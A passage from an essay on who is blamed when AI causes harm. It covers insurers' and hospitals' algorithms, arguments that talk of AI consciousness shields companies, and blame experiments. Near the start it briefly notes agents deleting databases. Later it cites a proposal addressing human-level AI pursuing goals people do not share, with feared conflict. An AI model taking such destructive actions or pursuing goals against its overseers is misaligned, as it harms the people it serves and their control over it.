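Approval after the fact is weaker still, because a person who reviews a log the next morning can report the damage but can't prevent it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and that nobody can simply take back a wrong output.

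Blame can depend on what human reviewers do, as a dispute over health insurance shows. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They say UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. According to Killoran and Park, the company says that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions.

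An employer normally answers for its employees' decisions, so UnitedHealth's reply doesn't by itself make the reviewers a crumple zone. But if the reviewers nearly always followed the algorithm, saying that a human decided would be as incomplete as saying that the algorithm did. Useful evidence would include how often reviewers overruled the algorithm and what happened to those who did so frequently.

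### The charge that talk of minds protects companies

A well-known example of moral outsourcing comes from Stanford's medical centre in December 2020. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, recalls that the centre planned to give only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors a COVID-19 vaccine in the first round, while some administrators and people working from home were on the list. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm, although people had chosen the rules it applied. Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

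Chowdhury's remedy is to name the people responsible. She told the podcast Future Around & Find Out that "AI isn't doing anything", and that people are to blame when someone loses a job or is refused medical cover.

In August 2026 she applied the same criticism to the debate about AI consciousness, in an op-ed that MIT Technology Review published in Japan as *論説：AIの「意識」論争は何を隠しているか* ("What is the debate over AI 'consciousness' hiding?"). Chowdhury argues that people who warn that AI is running out of control and people who ask whether it deserves rights both describe it as too advanced for anyone to be responsible for what it does. She adds that if the law made an AI system a person, victims might no longer be able to sue its developer for selling a faulty product, and the developer could argue that its AI "employee" had gone beyond what it was allowed to do.

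Several other writers make similar charges:

- A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls AI personhood a route to "responsibility laundering", because it would let people say that the agent did it.
- Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, expects belief in AI consciousness to lead to concern for AI welfare, then to legal rights, which would protect the models, data and hardware that companies control.
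- Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, see current worries about consciousness as proxy battles over moral and legal protection for AI.

In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang focuses more on customers. He thinks anyone who delegates a decision to a language model is trying to offload accountability for it. When a company presents its model as having a moral centre, it offers customers a way to give up their responsibilities. A manager who asks a chatbot which of two employees to dismiss can tell herself that something wise and impartial made the choice. Chiang overstates how common this motive is, since people also delegate to save time, but the manager is responsible for the dismissal whatever her motive.

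The phrase "AI makes a decision" treats two events as one. A system produces an output, and a person or institution chooses to act on it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that statutes use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for what systems do, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of saying that "AI verifies identity", a law could say which contractor uses which face-matching software, who developed it, and how close a match has to be.

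This advice would make many laws clearer, but it could also create crumple zones. If only people can "decide", a careless reader may conclude that whoever clicked the last button made the decision, such as the clerk with 24 seconds for each payment. Brookings partly guards against this by asking lawmakers to name everyone in the supply chain, including whoever sets a system's purpose and thresholds.

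### Replies to the charge

Companies can also gain by denying that machines have minds. When Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote that AI is not conscious, a commentary in Fortune (2025) accused him of a "thinly veiled agenda". The commentary argued that if AI can never be conscious, the companies that build it face no awkward ethical questions about how they treat it. UnitedHealth's defence also benefits from playing down what the machine did. So we can't tell whether a statement about AI serves a company's interests just from how human it makes the machine sound.

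Many people who stress how independently AI acts also want developers to have heavier duties. Scott Alexander, for example, supported laws on audits and off switches after the Hugging Face break-in. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject AI personhood and want natural persons to stay in control, partly because they worry about losing control of AI. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, wants developers to design agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe would place legal duties on the agents themselves, so that they have something to obey, but doesn't propose making them persons. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have the law treat an AI system as an agent, as a legal fiction, in order to trace fault to the people behind it.

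Chowdhury's description fits some proposals better. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people don't share, and fear a violent conflict. They propose giving such systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to hold property and make contracts, so that the systems have more to gain from cooperation. They aim to protect people, not companies. But if an AI system could own money, a developer might argue that victims should sue the system instead of the developer. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the developer liable as well, just as an employer can be liable alongside an employee.

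The motive behind a claim also doesn't settle whether it is true. A drug company profits from saying its drug works, which is a good reason to check its data, but the drug may still work. Chiang does offer separate arguments against machine consciousness. For example, Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes his remark that being open to the idea that language models are conscious is like being open to the idea that Microsoft Word is. Anthropic's commercial interests don't affect whether that comparison is a good one.

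A company can be responsible for harm its machine causes whether or not Chiang is right about minds, just as an owner can be responsible for harm a dog causes. But Chowdhury goes too far when she writes that harms occur because companies were negligent, since a careful company's product can also hurt someone.

Little evidence so far supports the charge as a prediction about courts. Air Canada lost its case, and California barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy before anyone was known to have won with that defence. The charge may be more accurate about public opinion, which experiments can test.

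### What experiments show about blame

Wording can shift blame even when no machine is involved. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a Mrs. Smith reaching for a napkin at dinner. They blamed her more when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled".

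*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from the 2018 sale of an AI-generated portrait at Christie's for $432,500. Before the sale, the auction house had announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective, and none to Robbie Barrat, the young programmer whose code the group had apparently reused.

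About 320 people read a story about an AI-generated picture that described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist in its own right. People who read the second description held the human artist less responsible for the outcome, but held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. Each shift was modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. When dividing a sum of money among the humans as a reward or a fine, they also assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger one to the technologist.

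Describing the AI as an agent therefore shifted responsibility away from its user and towards its builder. If this holds for commercial AI, human-like language would protect customers more than developers, which fits Chiang's worry better than Chowdhury's. But the builder in the story was an individual, and people may judge a large company differently.

Joo asked about companies directly, in three studies. In the first, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they gave the AI about 8% and the company about 35%. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was only a correlation, so Joo then varied how human the AI seemed.

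In the second study, 163 people read about either an unnamed program or an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. They rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. The AI was presented either as a plain algorithm or as Tony, a fun-loving guitar player who can make intentional decisions. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the parties, rather than rating each one separately.

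Petersen and Almor varied the grammar of the story rather than giving the AI a personality. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other a dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it. The table shows the average blame in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | AI, plain wording | AI, human-like wording | Company, plain wording | Company, human-like wording |
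|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, each party rated separately from 1 to 7 | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Tony, shares of 100% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Dr. A.I., each party rated separately out of 100 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

With human-like wording, the company's average blame fell only when people had to divide a fixed total. It was slightly higher when they could blame everyone as much as they liked, though both differences could be due to chance.

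Part of the conflict comes from the difference between ratings and shares. If we convert the Tay ratings into shares of all the blame, the company's share falls from 30.0% to 29.6% even though its rating went up, because the other ratings rose too. This explains only some of the drop in the Tony study. If the AI's extra share had come from everyone else in proportion, the company would have fallen from 29.5% to about 28%, not to 23%. The rest may be a real transfer of blame or may be chance. The drop was barely significant on Joo's one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant on the more usual two-sided test.

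Petersen and Almor report that human-like wording lowered blame for the company. The effect doesn't show in the simple averages, but it appears in a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI. With human-like wording, the less experienced students blamed the AI more, while the drop in blame for the company was stronger among the more experienced ones. If blame were simply moving from the company to the machine, we would expect both changes in the same people.

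Describing a machine as human-like often makes people blame it somewhat more, but doesn't reliably make them blame the company less. In all these experiments, the company got more of the blame than the AI did. However, the experiments were small, and each participant read only one or two stories. Years of advertisements that call a product a colleague might have a larger effect.

People who use AI don't seem to escape blame either. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people, repeated in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced something harmful with a standard language model, with one trained on that person's own earlier work, or with no AI. Blame did not differ significantly between the two models, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed the person more for using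 either model than for using no AI.

None of these experiments tests the moral crumple zone, because none includes a worker who was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham note that earlier research looked at people who supervise machines, but that little was known about blame when a person and a machine both act independently. Their three studies, with 628 participants, examine such cases.

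Joo's participants could give Tony a share of the blame, such as 10%, but a real jury dividing fault after a crash can't give any to the software, because software isn't a legal person. Jurors who feel that the machine was partly to blame have to add its share to the company's or the driver's. That choice matters a great deal when each percentage point is worth $1.29 million, as in the Tesla case.
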